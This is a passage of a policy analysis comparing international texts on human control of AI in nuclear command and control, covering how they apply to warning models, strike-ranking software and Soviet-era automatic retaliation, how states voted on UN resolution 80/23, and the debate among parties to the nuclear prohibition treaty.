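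The leader chooses, so the Lima sentence is satisfied. It would be satisfied even if he never learned that the other thirty-seven existed.

The 2022 pledge clearly applies here, because advice on what to strike informs the decision. It requires human control and involvement in producing the advice, but does not forbid the model. How much human control and involvement it requires depends on what the model does. In the United States, military commands nominate, vet and select nuclear targets in advance, according to Su and colleagues. If the model only reorders plans that people have vetted, a government could reasonably argue that it has kept the pledge. If the model composes new plans during the crisis, somebody would have to review them, and there may not be time.

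Resolution 80/23 again allows the model under human control and oversight. The clause on initiating decisions has no effect, because the leader is already deciding. The Assembly mentions shorter response times among its concerns but sets no minimum time for deliberation.

Another problem is that none of the wordings addresses the quality of the AI's advice. Su and colleagues point out that there have been too few nuclear crises to train a model on, so developers may turn to large language models, which generate text from patterns in very large collections of writing. They cite several studies and war games in which such models showed a potential to contribute to escalation or nuclear use. A leader could follow bad advice from such a model and still be in control under every one of these texts.

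### Retaliation that a person switches on in advance

The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter so that it could strike back even if an attack had killed its leaders. Published accounts disagree on how much of it was automatic.

Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, based his account on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and with American officials. He describes these steps:

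1. In a crisis, the general staff activates a radio station by sending it part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Devices at the station register whether communications with the general staff have broken off and whether nuclear explosions have occurred nearby.
3. If so, the station composes a launch order and transmits it to communications rockets as far as 600 miles away.
4. These rockets launch themselves and, during a flight of about thirty minutes, signal the nuclear missiles to fire without any action by their crews.

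Only a small team at the station carries out "certain mechanical procedures". Blair says the Soviets tested the arrangement in November 1984, when a rocket relayed the order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes a more cautious system. Under the original plan, the rockets would have launched automatically if the activated command post received no order to stop within a certain time. Soviet planners rejected this because they might not have been able to halt the process, and "by all indications" they never deployed it. In the deployed version, a person at a central or reserve command centre has to order the launch. Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, an extract from a book on AI, also describes a person making the final decision, in this case a junior officer in a bunker.

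Two of the three accounts therefore put a person at the end of the process, but the evidence is thin. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* acknowledges that almost no information exists on the Russian command system, and it relies heavily on a later book by Blair himself.

The Lima sentence is hardest to apply to the fully automatic version. A defender could say that a human made the decision when switching the system on, much as a person decides in a will what happens after their death. A critic could answer that nobody decided to use nuclear weapons on the day, because sensors determined that the conditions were met. The sentence does not specify how long before a launch the human decision may come, so it does not settle the dispute. If activation is enough, a government could leave the system running for years and still claim to have kept its promise.

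The 2022 pledge excludes this version more clearly, because detecting the explosions and composing the order are surely critical to "executing" a decision, and nobody controls either step. Blair's team might count as involved, but the pledge also requires control.

The demand in resolution 80/23 that human control and oversight be "maintained" also excludes the rejected Soviet plan. The leaders could have sent a stop order as long as they lived, but their oversight would have ended with their deaths, which is when the system was supposed to act. The clause about initiating decisions would not apply, because it covers only systems that integrate AI, and these accounts describe Perimeter as a set of sensors and fixed rules. The clause would apply if the same machine used a trained model to detect explosions.

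The version with an officer in the bunker comes much closer to meeting all three texts. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* quotes an account in which that officer might be 25 years old, just out of the academy, and know little except that the line to the general staff was dead and the instruments had registered an attack. None of the wordings says which human must be in control or what that person must know. Blair adds that American commanders also had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions, at least until the mid-1980s. Such delegation is also compatible with all three texts, although it may take the decision away from the President.

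### The results compared

| System | Lima sentence, 2024 | Three-power pledge, 2022, and Seoul text | Resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that filters warning data and raises an alert | Allowed | Allowed if people control and take part in whatever filtering is critical | Allowed under human control and oversight; a literal reading of "initiate decisions" might forbid the alert |
| Model that ranks strike options | Allowed | Allowed if people control and take part in preparing the advice | Allowed under human control and oversight |
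| Automatic retaliation, switched on in advance | Unclear; depends on whether switching it on is the decision | Excluded | Excluded by the demand; the clause on initiating decisions applies only if the system uses AI |
| The same, but a duty officer orders the launch | Allowed | Probably allowed; missiles that then fire without crews are a doubtful point | Probably allowed |

The doubt in the last row is about execution. A government could argue that the officer's order was the critical action and that the missiles only carried it out. The US Congress came closer to settling this for American forces in its 2024 declaration on AI, which calls for "positive human actions in execution" of the President's decisions. That principle seems to require people to act after the decision, but it does not cover the information on which the President decides.

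### Heavy use of AI under a narrow promise

As the table shows, the Lima sentence would change little. A state could still use models to detect missiles, estimate the scale of an attack, rank the responses and choose the communication links. A president who approved the recommended strike after looking at one screen would have made the decision, even though everything he knew about the situation came from software.

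A comparison reproduced by the Observer Research Foundation finds interest among American, Chinese and Russian sources in using AI for early warning and to support commanders. Russian sources also mention using it in planning for retaliation. The comparison covers what people in those countries write, so it does not establish what their forces have installed.

From the start, American policy has combined human authorisation with automation of earlier steps in the decision. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which proposed the principle of human authorisation in 2021, also predicted that AI would "help automate some of the intermediate stages of the decision process" in both nuclear and conventional operations, a prediction Kimball quotes. The two positions are consistent if human control means control over the final authorisation, but they may conflict if it means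 control over every critical action that informs that authorisation.

The Lima sentence, the 2022 pledge and the Assembly's demand all use the verb "maintain", which means governments should keep people in charge of whatever technology they adopt. None of the three is a moratorium on AI in NC3. A moratorium would commit states not to do something specific, such as installing trained models in attack assessment, for a set period or until some condition is met. The 2022 draft of the NPT final document, which Williams quotes, came closer to a moratorium by using "refrain from any actions" for technologies that could increase nuclear risk.

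The only restraint of that type in resolution 80/23 is the clause against AI autonomously initiating decisions. It limits what an AI system may do and leaves states free to put AI anywhere in NC3. States would also give up little by accepting the clause for now. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because even the AI his forces were introducing for routine tasks was not fully tested. The word "currently" suggests that this is a technical judgement he might revise, whereas a moratorium would commit his government whatever the technology could do.

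### Whether the Swiss complaint is fair

Switzerland voted for resolution 80/23 but complained, according to UN Transcripts, that it overlooks what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons. The three tests mostly support this complaint. The resolution is clear only about fully automatic retaliation. For the warning filter and the ranking model, it requires control and oversight but does not specify whether an officer who sees only the output has either.

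In the resolution, the Assembly asked the nuclear-weapon states to supply this detail themselves, by publishing policies that put human control into practice. That was reasonable, since these states know their own systems, which differ, and 193 governments could hardly write operating rules for them. The other two wordings are no more precise, and governments have shown little sign of supplying the detail. In 2025, when a member of the House of Lords asked about AI in NC3, the British defence ministry answered that research on the risks of "sensitive applications" was under way.

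The Assembly could have been more specific without asking for secrets, because states have already discussed human control over autonomous weapons in some depth. According to a 2024 UN report on that debate, summarised by Su and colleagues, states considered it necessary for operators to have enough information about the weapon and its surroundings. The report also lists abilities operators need, including exercising judgement, limiting how long a system runs and interrupting it. Each of these requirements could be adapted to NC3. For example, warning officers could see the separate infrared and radar readings as well as a model's score, and a retaliation system could switch itself off after some hours unless a leader renewed the order.

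Nuclear weapons also raise two difficulties that this list does not resolve. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, so a person supervising "on the loop" has to intervene before launch. A nuclear-armed state may also want its forces to retaliate after an attack has killed the people in control, and Perimeter was built for that purpose. A requirement of continuous human control implies that some surviving person must be able to decide not to retaliate. Mexico's text does not mention this case, and a government with a system like Perimeter would want to know how the requirement applies there before accepting it.

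Su and colleagues propose that states discuss human control in nuclear systems one function at a time, separately from the talks on autonomous weapons. The Conference on Disarmament or the First Committee could commission a study and ask governments which risks they consider most serious. That would also answer Switzerland's other objection, that the resolution did not say concretely how the work should continue.

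## Which states back the language and which resist it

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said publicly that people should control the use of nuclear weapons. None of them voted for General Assembly resolution 80/23, which calls for this. Nearly all the allies that rely on American nuclear weapons abstained, although several had asked for human control in other papers. Comparing a government's record across forums helps show whether it objects to the principle or only to being asked about it.

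### The nine nuclear-armed states and five texts

"No position found" means no published list or statement shows whether the state backs or resists the language. Accounts of the Seoul summit, for example, give the number of supporters but few of their names.

| State | 2022 pledge | Political Declaration | Seoul, 2024 | Resolution 80/23 | A Coruña, 2026 | Own statement on human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
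| United States | Co-author | Sponsor | Endorsed | Against | Did not endorse | National report, 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Co-author | Endorsed | Co-hosted; no endorsement found | Against | Endorsed | The 2022 pledge |
| France | Co-author | Endorsed | No position found | Against | Endorsed | The 2022 pledge |
| China | Did not join | Not on the November 2023 list | Did not endorse | Abstained | Did not endorse | Lima affirmation, 2024 |
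| Russia | Did not join | Not on the November 2023 list | Did not take part | Against | Did not take part | National report, 2026 |
| India | No position found | Had not signed by March 2024 | No position found | Abstained | Did not endorse | Statements of 2025 and 2026 |
| Pakistan | No position found | Had not signed by March 2024 | No position found | Abstained | Endorsed | Submission to the Secretary-General, 2025 |
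| Israel | No position found | Had not signed by March 2024 | No position found | Against | Did not endorse | No position found |
| North Korea | No position found | Not on the November 2023 list | No position found | Against | Did not endorse | No position found |

The revised Political Declaration and the A Coruña document have no nuclear clause, so a government could sign either without accepting any explicit commitment about its nuclear forces. Only the vote on resolution 80/23 recorded the positions of all nine nuclear-armed states. China, India and Pakistan abstained in the First Committee vote, according to the United Nations roll call dated 31 October 2025.

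France and Britain promised human control in 2022 but voted against Mexico's 2025 resolution demanding it. They said the text left out the benefits of AI. That objection does not apply to the last operative paragraph, which only puts the subject on the next year's agenda, yet both governments voted against it when the committee took a separate vote on it. They did not oppose resolution 80/58, on military AI in general, and both endorsed the A Coruña document. They seem willing to discuss military AI, but not its use in nuclear forces.

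This position can be defended coherently. If a government writes its own pledge, only that government can interpret it, but if it votes for a demand, it concedes that other states may set terms for its command system. Neither France nor Britain has made that argument in public.

The American record changed more. The United States helped write the 2022 sentence, put it into the Political Declaration, took it out, and then endorsed nearly the same words in Seoul. In 2025 it voted against both resolutions on military AI, and in 2026 it stayed out of the A Coruña document. The change of president in January 2025 explains most of this, although the sentence was removed from the declaration under Biden. Throughout, Washington kept a promise of human control in its own policy, but it stopped endorsing the sentence jointly with other governments. That matters to a rival because a government can reword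 its national policy whenever it likes, as Washington did in 2026.

### India's position

India set out its view twice in 2026, in the Conference on Disarmament in February and in the First Committee in October.

India's Foreign Secretary, Vikram Misri, said in Geneva on 24 February that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Ballawar, who once worked in the Indian foreign ministry's policy planning division. India also stressed that AI-assisted military systems in general need human judgement to comply with the laws of war and limit operational risks. It warned that too much attention to the dangers could stigmatise technologies that developing countries need. Ballawar cites an Indian framework on "Trustworthy AI in the Defence Sector", built on reliability, safety and transparency, as evidence that New Delhi is putting the principle into practice. The evidence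 would be stronger if the framework were known to apply to nuclear forces, which Ballawar does not claim.

News India Times reported that Manish Tewari, speaking for India in New York on 19 October, said AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions". He also said that India supports the principle that humans "should" take the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year earlier, India had said that humans "would" take such decisions. If the change was deliberate, India has moved from describing its own practice to supporting a norm for every nuclear-armed state, but one changed verb in a newspaper quotation is thin evidence of a new policy.

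The promise covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it, so it is similar in scope to the sentence Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima. India wants to keep other uses of AI in NC3 open because it sees possible benefits.

In the same October speech, India offered no legal commitment on human control, but it went further on other nuclear questions. It reaffirmed its policy of no first use, meaning that it would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation, and its promise not to use them against states that have none. It said it was prepared to turn both into multilateral legal arrangements. It also repeated its call for nuclear-armed states to take their weapons off high alert and stop aiming them at one another.

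India's no-first-use policy makes the promise on AI easier to accept than it is for some other states. A government that will retaliate only after an attack has less reason to decide while the missiles are still in the air, so it has less need for software that saves minutes. Ballawar argues that Indian doctrine presumes a deliberate decision by political leaders, which heavy automation would undermine.

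Ballawar also suggests that India abstained because it thought the resolution took too little account of nuclear-armed states outside the NPT and might create unequal obligations, though India did not give this explanation in the committee. The resolution's text only partly supports it. The request to publish policies applies to the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT but not to India, so India would have had less to do than they would. If inequality troubled the Indian delegation, it was probably inequality of status. The day before the vote, its delegate told the committee that India's standing as a nuclear power was not "a status for others to grant" (UN Transcripts).

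### Pakistan's position

In its 2025 submission to the Secretary-General, Pakistan proposed that states negotiate a commitment to human control over decisions on nuclear use. It then abstained on a resolution calling for human control. Two months later, it endorsed the A Coruña document, which does not cover nuclear weapons.

In separate votes on two paragraphs of Mexico's text, Pakistan was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the sixth preambular paragraph, on the limits of AI systems. It had raised much the same fear of accidental war in its submission. But it abstained on the paragraph that kept the subject on the Assembly's agenda, which fits its wish to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament instead.

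Endorsing A Coruña required much less of Pakistan. India is not on the Spanish Foreign Ministry's list of endorsers. Pakistan may have liked the contrast with India, though it has published nothing that confirms this.

Pakistan has also made no promise about its own weapons. Its proposals call for states to negotiate human control together, while India has simply declared it. Otherwise their positions are close. Both governments accept the principle, abstained, and regard the Conference on Disarmament as the proper place for nuclear negotiations. Their published views would allow a joint sentence like the Lima one, but after the fighting of 2025 they are unlikely to issue one soon.

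### The 2025 vote by group

The First Committee's roll call shows how each group divided on Mexico's draft.

| Group | In favour | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed states (9) | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| NATO members without nuclear weapons of their own (29) | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Australia, Japan and South Korea | 1 (Australia) | 0 | 2 |
| EU members outside NATO (4) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| New Agenda Coalition (6) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
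| Association of Southeast Asian Nations (11) | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Stockholm Initiative, as of 2024 (14) | 4 | 1 (Argentina) | 9 |
| Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative (12) | 6 | 0 | 6 |

NATO's three nuclear-armed members, the United States, the United Kingdom and France, voted against, and every other NATO member abstained. The European Union split by NATO membership, with Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta voting in favour and all the EU's NATO members abstaining except France.

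Votes within the Stockholm Initiative followed the same pattern. The nine members under an American nuclear guarantee abstained, and four of the other five (Ethiopia, Jordan, Kazakhstan and Switzerland) voted in favour. Six months earlier, the group had asked the five nuclear-weapon states to commit to human control. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative split evenly, which may also explain why its working paper for the 2026 Review Conference uses older wording.

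The vote on the resolution split mainly between states that rely on nuclear weapons, whether their own or an ally's, and states that do not. The Observer Research Foundation sees a divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as one limit on the resolution, but 43 states without nuclear weapons also withheld their support, and 31 of them are protected by American ones. Some votes do not fit this pattern. Bhutan, Fiji, Mongolia and Serbia abstained, and neither Argentina nor Burundi has an obvious nuclear reason to oppose the text.

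### Testing the explanations

Alliance loyalty explains more of the vote than anything else, but the non-nuclear allies did not always vote with the alliance's nuclear powers. The committee voted on three contested nuclear drafts on the same day. All 29 non-nuclear NATO members joined France, Britain and the United States in voting against the New Agenda Coalition's resolution, which urges faster disarmament. All 29 voted for a meeting to help people harmed by nuclear use and testing, while France and Britain voted against it and the United States abstained. All 29 abstained on the draft about AI in nuclear command. Because they voted together each time, they almost certainly consulted one another, and they appear to have judged each text by how closely it affected the forces that protect them.

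A government that depends on American warning and command systems shares Washington's interest in how those systems work and may hope that AI will improve them, so loyalty may not be the best word for its vote. The roll call doesn't show whether a government voted out of deference or common interest.

Allied governments in the Pacific also split. Australia voted in favour, while Japan and South Korea abstained. Judging by the votes on the two separate paragraphs, Japan and South Korea seem to have had different reasons for abstaining.

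| State | Limits of AI systems | Place on the 2026 agenda | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | For | For | For |
| Japan, Canada and Belgium | Abstained | For | Abstained |
| South Korea | Against | Abstained | Abstained |
| Pakistan | For | Abstained | Abstained |
| Switzerland | Abstained | For | For |
| North Korea | Abstained | Abstained | Against |
| China and India | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
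| France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States | Against | Against | Against |

Japan, Canada and Belgium wanted the Assembly to return to the subject, so they either objected to this text or found it awkward to support while their protectors opposed it. South Korea's position is less clear. In April 2025 it had sent the Secretary-General the nuclear wording from its Seoul summit, yet it was the only non-nuclear ally under an American guarantee to vote against the paragraph on AI's limits. Its delegate spoke after the vote, but only about the New Agenda Coalition's draft (UN Transcripts).

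Russia called for votes against the text but got little support from its allies. In its military alliance, the Collective Security Treaty Organization, Belarus abstained and Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan voted in favour.

Secrecy about NC3 does not seem to have been the main worry, although Russia did call the subject extremely sensitive. States worried about secrecy had most reason to oppose the paragraph asking nuclear-weapon states to publish how they keep people in control. Any delegation could have called for a separate vote on it, but none did. Mexico may have prevented that objection by making the reports voluntary and adding a security exception. Secrecy remains a plausible motive for China and Israel, but it has little to do with the positions of Portugal or Iceland.

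The choice of forum clearly matters to Russia and Pakistan, but the evidence for India is mixed. At the same session, India said that a proposed group of experts on verifying disarmament should work under the Conference on Disarmament, but still voted for the group. It could likewise have voted for Mexico's text despite any concern about the forum, so its 2025 complaint about unclear concepts deserves to be taken at face value.

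The vote counts offer some evidence that states objected to the wording. The paragraph on AI's limits received 94 votes, compared with 101 for the agenda paragraph and 115 for the whole text, although fewer delegations voted on the individual paragraphs. Australia and Switzerland voted yes, so the complaint that the text omits AI's benefits did not compel anyone to abstain. A successor resolution with a paragraph on benefits would show whether Japan's complaint was sincere. It would probably not change the votes of France, Britain or the United States, which voted against even the agenda paragraph.

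The remaining possible explanation is military advantage. The Arms Control Association links the American votes to President Trump's call for "global dominance in artificial intelligence". But the quoted American objection, to a "global governance regime", was about the general resolution on military AI. Resolution 80/23 allows any amount of AI under human control, so a state that wanted every advantage from the technology could have voted for it without giving anything up. Competition is a much better explanation of why no nuclear-armed state has offered to keep AI out of any part of its command system.

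### Moratorium or affirmation

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has promised in any of these forums to pause any use of AI in its own nuclear command, control and communications. The United States, Britain, France, China, Russia and India have each affirmed that people keep control or make the decision, but none has said it had to change anything to make that true.

Pakistan has come closest to asking for restraint, with proposals on pre-emptive strikes and on AI directed at other states' NC3 that would limit what a government may do with the technology. But these are subjects for a negotiation that has not begun, and neither would keep AI out of a state's own early warning systems. The Stockholm Initiative's request that the five nuclear-weapon states not interfere with other states' NC3 would not do so either.

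The 118 states that voted for General Assembly resolution 80/23 supported one narrow restraint, a clause saying that AI systems will not autonomously initiate decisions on nuclear use. None of these states has nuclear weapons, so the restraint would apply to other states. Iran went a little further in explaining its position, saying that nuclear decision-making must "never be delegated to autonomous systems". That wording still covers only the decision, so it would not restrict a model that sorts satellite readings.

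Outside government, the European Leadership Network proposed a moratorium on high-risk models, and Guterres once urged states to avoid combining AI with nuclear weapons "at all costs" before returning to narrower language. Egypt and Iran wanted Mexico's text to go further, but even they did not use their published explanations to ask nuclear-armed states to keep AI out of early warning.

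## Risk reduction or disarmament

The parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) reject nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening a nuclear reply. In March 2025 they also rejected the idea that a state can behave responsibly with nuclear weapons. Yet on 4 December 2026 they called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, which France, the United Kingdom and the United States had listed in 2022 among their "responsible practices". Their statements combine two arguments that are usually opposed, one for securing human control now and one against counting such promises as progress.

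### The case for securing human control now

This argument starts from a forecast that nuclear weapons will exist for years. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and Khalilur Rahman, the president of the General Assembly, told the TPNW's review conference that the total is likely to grow, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). A nuclear-armed state that joins the TPNW must take its weapons out of operation immediately, but the parties decided in 2022 to give it up to ten years to destroy them, with a possible five-year extension, as documents reprinted by King's College London show. Even if all nine nuclear-armed states joined now, they could still have warheads to guard in the mid-2030s.

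Critics can object that the governments making this forecast are the ones making it come true. Indonesia, speaking for the Non-Aligned states in Geneva in 2024, said that disarmament "must not be conditional on the geopolitical security environment", according to the United Nations record. This is a good objection to governments that use the forecast as an excuse. But the forecast is probably still right, and a state without nuclear weapons can blame the nine nuclear-armed states for that and still want precautions.

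The next premise is that AI could make accidental use more likely. The Holy See, a party to the TPNW, told the 2026 NPT Review Conference that AI in nuclear systems could increase misjudgement, speed up escalation and leave people less time to decide. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, thinks the danger is growing as the nuclear powers talk to one another less. Neither quantifies the risk, and Australia and Switzerland have argued that AI might also reduce it.

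A better objection is that the harm a false alarm can do depends on how quickly a government plans to react. The TPNW parties complained in 2022 that many weapons are "on high alert and ready to be launched within minutes". If preparing a missile took days, crews would have time to discover that a model had misread a heat signature. Lowering alert levels would do more for safety than any promise about software, and would also protect against errors unrelated to AI. Supporters of human control can reply that most nuclear-armed states have already accepted it, while the nuclear-weapon states have shown little interest in de-alerting.

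On this argument, states should therefore secure human control now. The Nobel Laureate Assembly, a Chicago meeting of about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts in July 2025, defended modest steps of this kind. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published the text they issued as *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025). The Nobel Laureate Assembly's *Primer on Nuclear Declaration* explains that the aim is "not to rebuild the world overnight" but to stop the danger from getting worse.

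A joint promise to keep people in control of nuclear weapons might change nothing in today's command systems, because six nuclear-armed governments say that people already control their weapons or take the decision to use them. It could matter later, if a general wanted to hand more of the work to software and a colleague could point to the promise. That benefit is speculative, but the promise would require very little of the governments.

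### The case against counting it as progress

Opponents of risk reduction object first that it makes nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Acheson (2025), in *Nuclear Ban Daily, Vol. 5, No. 3*, quotes the TPNW parties' March 2025 declaration, which rejects "any notion of so-called 'responsible' behaviour" with nuclear weapons. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), also rejected the idea that governments can manage arsenals responsibly when the 2026 conference opened. The worry is that a government can say "a human is always in charge" to reassure voters who might otherwise ask why it has the weapons at all.

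Demanding a precaution does not have to mean approving of the activity. A court can order a factory to filter its smoke until it closes without endorsing the factory. Whether a text on human control implies approval of nuclear weapons depends largely on who writes it. The three Western powers presented human control as a sign of their own good conduct, while Mexico presented it as something the world demands of them. None of the critics has shown that promising human control made an arsenal more popular or helped it last longer, though that would be very hard to show.

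The critics' next premise, that humans in control can also start a nuclear war, is true, since people ordered the only two nuclear attacks in history. In their 2022 declaration, the TPNW parties worried about a detonation "by accident, miscalculation or design". Human control guards against accidents that software causes. It helps against miscalculation only if the person in charge has information that did not come from the same software, and it does nothing about a deliberate attack. It would also leave deterrence in place. According to Jiji Press' *核禁条約、初の再検討会議開幕*, Setsuko Thurlow, a 94-year-old survivor of Hiroshima, told the 2026 conference that deterrence is madness and an illusion, and that the nuclear-armed states use it to hold the world hostage.

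Nobody has proposed human control as a way to prevent deliberate war. It closes off one route to catastrophe, which is worth doing unless it makes another more likely. That could happen if a leader who trusted his command system completely became more willing to make threats. There is no known example of this, whereas Stanislav Petrov did reject a false alarm in 1983.

The last premise is that nuclear-weapon states offer risk reduction in place of the disarmament they owe under Article VI of the NPT. There is considerable evidence for this charge. After the 2026 Review Conference failed, ICAN's Seth Shelden accused the nuclear-armed states and some allies of "frustrating disarmament efforts, expanding arsenals and provoking proliferation" (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). The final draft no longer included the direct call on Russia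 and the United States to negotiate a successor to New START. Reaching Critical Will said the draft "conveys the sense that it was written by the nuclear-armed States" (quoted by Rauf in InDepthNews).

If those states were using risk reduction to delay disarmament, however, one would expect them to offer it generously. The sentence on human control was also missing from the final draft, and the remaining risk-reduction measures were voluntary. The other parties got neither disarmament nor much risk reduction, so they had no bargain to reject. The charge is a good reason not to count a promise of human control towards Article VI, but a poor reason to stop asking for one.

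The two sides disagree about whether a safer arsenal weakens the pressure to abolish it. The Stockholm Initiative's "stepping stones" are based on the assumption that small measures make larger ones possible, while many campaigners expect governments to stop at the small measures. Neither side has much evidence. A government that is unsure can ask for human control and refuse to give anyone credit for it, which is roughly what the TPNW parties did.

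### What deterrence looks like to those who rely on it

Germany, which has American protection, told the 2026 NPT Review Conference that it must concentrate on strengthening deterrence and defence within NATO and the European Union. It added that NATO had never stood in the way of nuclear disarmament and that Germany's commitment to the treaty was unshakeable. IALANA (2026), an association of lawyers against nuclear arms, records the statement and the reply from ICAN's German branch, which accused the government of managing the status quo, offering no new disarmament initiative and staying silent on President Trump's nuclear threats.

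Governments that rely on deterrence have little reason to see human control as a substitute for disarmament, because keeping a person in charge is already part of meeting the "always/never" requirement for their forces. Pakistan made a similar argument in 2025, saying that deterrence depends on human rationality and political judgement. This link to deterrence also makes abolitionists suspicious of promises to keep human control, which lower the risk of accident but make deterrence easier to defend.

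Doubts about immediate disarmament extend beyond the allies. Switzerland, which has no nuclear guarantee, attended the TPNW's 2025 meeting as an observer and argued that the security environment made it the wrong time to join the treaty, according to Acheson. Austria answered that nuclear weapons offer "an illusion of security" resting on unacceptable risks for everyone. Despite this disagreement, both governments supported human control by voting for resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command and control.

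Japan did not even send an observer to the 2026 conference. The conference's president, South African ambassador Xolisa Mabhongo, said he hoped Japan and others would eventually understand the need to join.

### Phrases written for both sides

Governments that wanted support from both camps usually attached a reservation to their risk-reduction language.

| Text | Reservation | Result |
|---|---|---|
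| Three-power working paper, July 2022 | Risk reduction "does not replace disarmament obligations" | No other nuclear-weapon state joined |
| Last draft of the NPT final document, August 2022 | Risk reduction is "neither a substitute nor a prerequisite" for disarmament | Russia blocked the document |
| Stockholm Initiative paper, 2024 | Risk reduction is "not a substitute for disarmament" | No vote |
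| Seoul summit document, September 2024 | "[W]ithout prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons" | 61 governments supported it |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | "[P]ending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" | 118 in favour, 9 against, 44 abstaining |

A nuclear-weapon state gives up very little by agreeing that risk reduction is no substitute for disarmament, because it can accept that it owes something more and still keep every warhead. The phrase also addresses only the charge that risk reduction replaces disarmament, not the complaint about legitimacy. In August 2022, NPT drafters dropped a sentence that would have addressed that complaint. The words "nor a prerequisite" did help disarmament supporters, because a nuclear-weapon state could not then insist on finishing its risk-reduction work before it disarmed.

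"Pending the total elimination" suggests a time limit but sets no date, unlike the ten-year limit under the TPNW. A TPNW party can read the phrase as "for the short time that remains", and a nuclear-armed state can read it as "indefinitely". In their 2022 declaration, the TPNW parties used it to insist that nuclear-armed states never use or threaten to use their weapons, whereas the General Assembly attached it to a demand for human control. António Guterres used similar wording when he opened the 2026 NPT conference, saying that "until nuclear weapons are eliminated, humanity never cedes control over their use", according to TASS's *Guterres warns AI and quantum computing technologies exacerbate nuclear threat*.

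The reservation probably helped to win votes among supporters of abolition. Of the 16 sponsors of resolution 80/23, 13 are parties to the TPNW and the other three, Brazil, Colombia and Equatorial Guinea, have signed it. They could hardly have sponsored a text that seemed to accept nuclear weapons indefinitely. But not all TPNW parties and signatories were persuaded. Fiji and Mongolia, both parties, abstained in committee, and the Central African Republic, a signatory, voted against the resolution in the Assembly. Egypt, which is outside the treaty, regretted that the text had lost so much of its ambition.

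The reference to elimination seems to have made no difference among states that rely on nuclear weapons. The opponents who explained their votes on resolution 80/23 did not object to it, and the three Western powers restated their commitment to Article VI. Because every state can repeat this wording, it is unlikely to persuade those that object to something else.

In its 2026 working paper, the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, whose members include American allies and TPNW parties such as Mexico, listed risk-reduction measures and also called for the "urgent development" of new, verifiable arms control arrangements to follow New START (copy published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). Whether states have acted on that request is easier to check than whether they have honored a reservation, since anyone can see whether negotiations have begun.

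### How AI reached the prohibition treaty

The TPNW bans the possession, use and threat of use of nuclear weapons, and does not mention AI or command systems. The parties did not mention AI in the declaration of their first meeting, held in Vienna in June 2022, five weeks before the three Western powers published their pledge. They expressed concern about accidents and high alert levels, and promised to support measures that effectively contribute to disarmament, including "interim measures to reduce the risk of use and threat of use".

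The agenda for the third meeting of parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), held in New York in March 2025, had no item on AI, according to the United Nations' *Draft report of the third Meeting of States Parties* (2025). Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the Third Meeting of States Parties* lists nearly forty working papers, mostly from campaign groups, and none has AI in its title. A few may still discuss it, such as a University of Glasgow project's paper on disarmament in the "third nuclear age". The meeting's main subject was deterrence. The parties declared that it raises the risk of nuclear war, according to UNA-UK's *TPNW states reject nuclear deterrence as a legitimate security strategy*.

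At that meeting, the treaty's scientific advisers urged the parties to build their own capacity to analyse nuclear forces and to seek studies through the General Assembly. They noted in Reaching Critical Will's *Nuclear Ban Daily* (2025) that the last UN study of developments in nuclear weapons appeared in 1991. A new study could examine how far governments have automated early warning. Without something like it, the parties have to rely on what the nuclear-armed states choose to publish.

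Individual members then took AI to other forums, beginning with Mexico's consultations on resolution 80/23 in July 2025. When the TPNW's first review conference met from 30 November to 4 December 2026, governments and organisations raised AI in nuclear command and control as a new risk, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. Do Hung Viet, who had written human control into the NPT drafts in May and later removed it, spoke there as Vietnam's ambassador. His three priorities, which did not include AI, were wider membership, awareness of the humanitarian harm, and work with scientists, survivors and campaigners.

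In the final declaration, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, the parties described AI and other new technologies as a possible source of greater nuclear danger in both command systems and early warning, and asked the nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control. By naming early warning separately, they avoided the dispute over whether the term NC3 includes it. The AP summary does not specify whether humans should control the warning software or only the weapons. It also does not mention any request that governments publish their policies, which the Assembly had asked them to do in 2025.

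### Why the parties asked for it

Accounts of the conference give no reason for the call, but the parties' earlier texts suggest possible reasons. Their 2022 support for interim measures already allowed for such a call. They also regard a nuclear explosion as a danger to every country, whatever its government thinks of the weapons, so they can want fewer accidents without accepting deterrence.

The warning about AI also supports their case against deterrence. In 2025 they argued that deterrence "is posited on the very existence of nuclear risk". If software makes that risk harder to understand, deterrence looks like a worse policy because it depends on managing the risk. But a government that wants to keep its arsenal could cite the same facts to argue for better safeguards instead.

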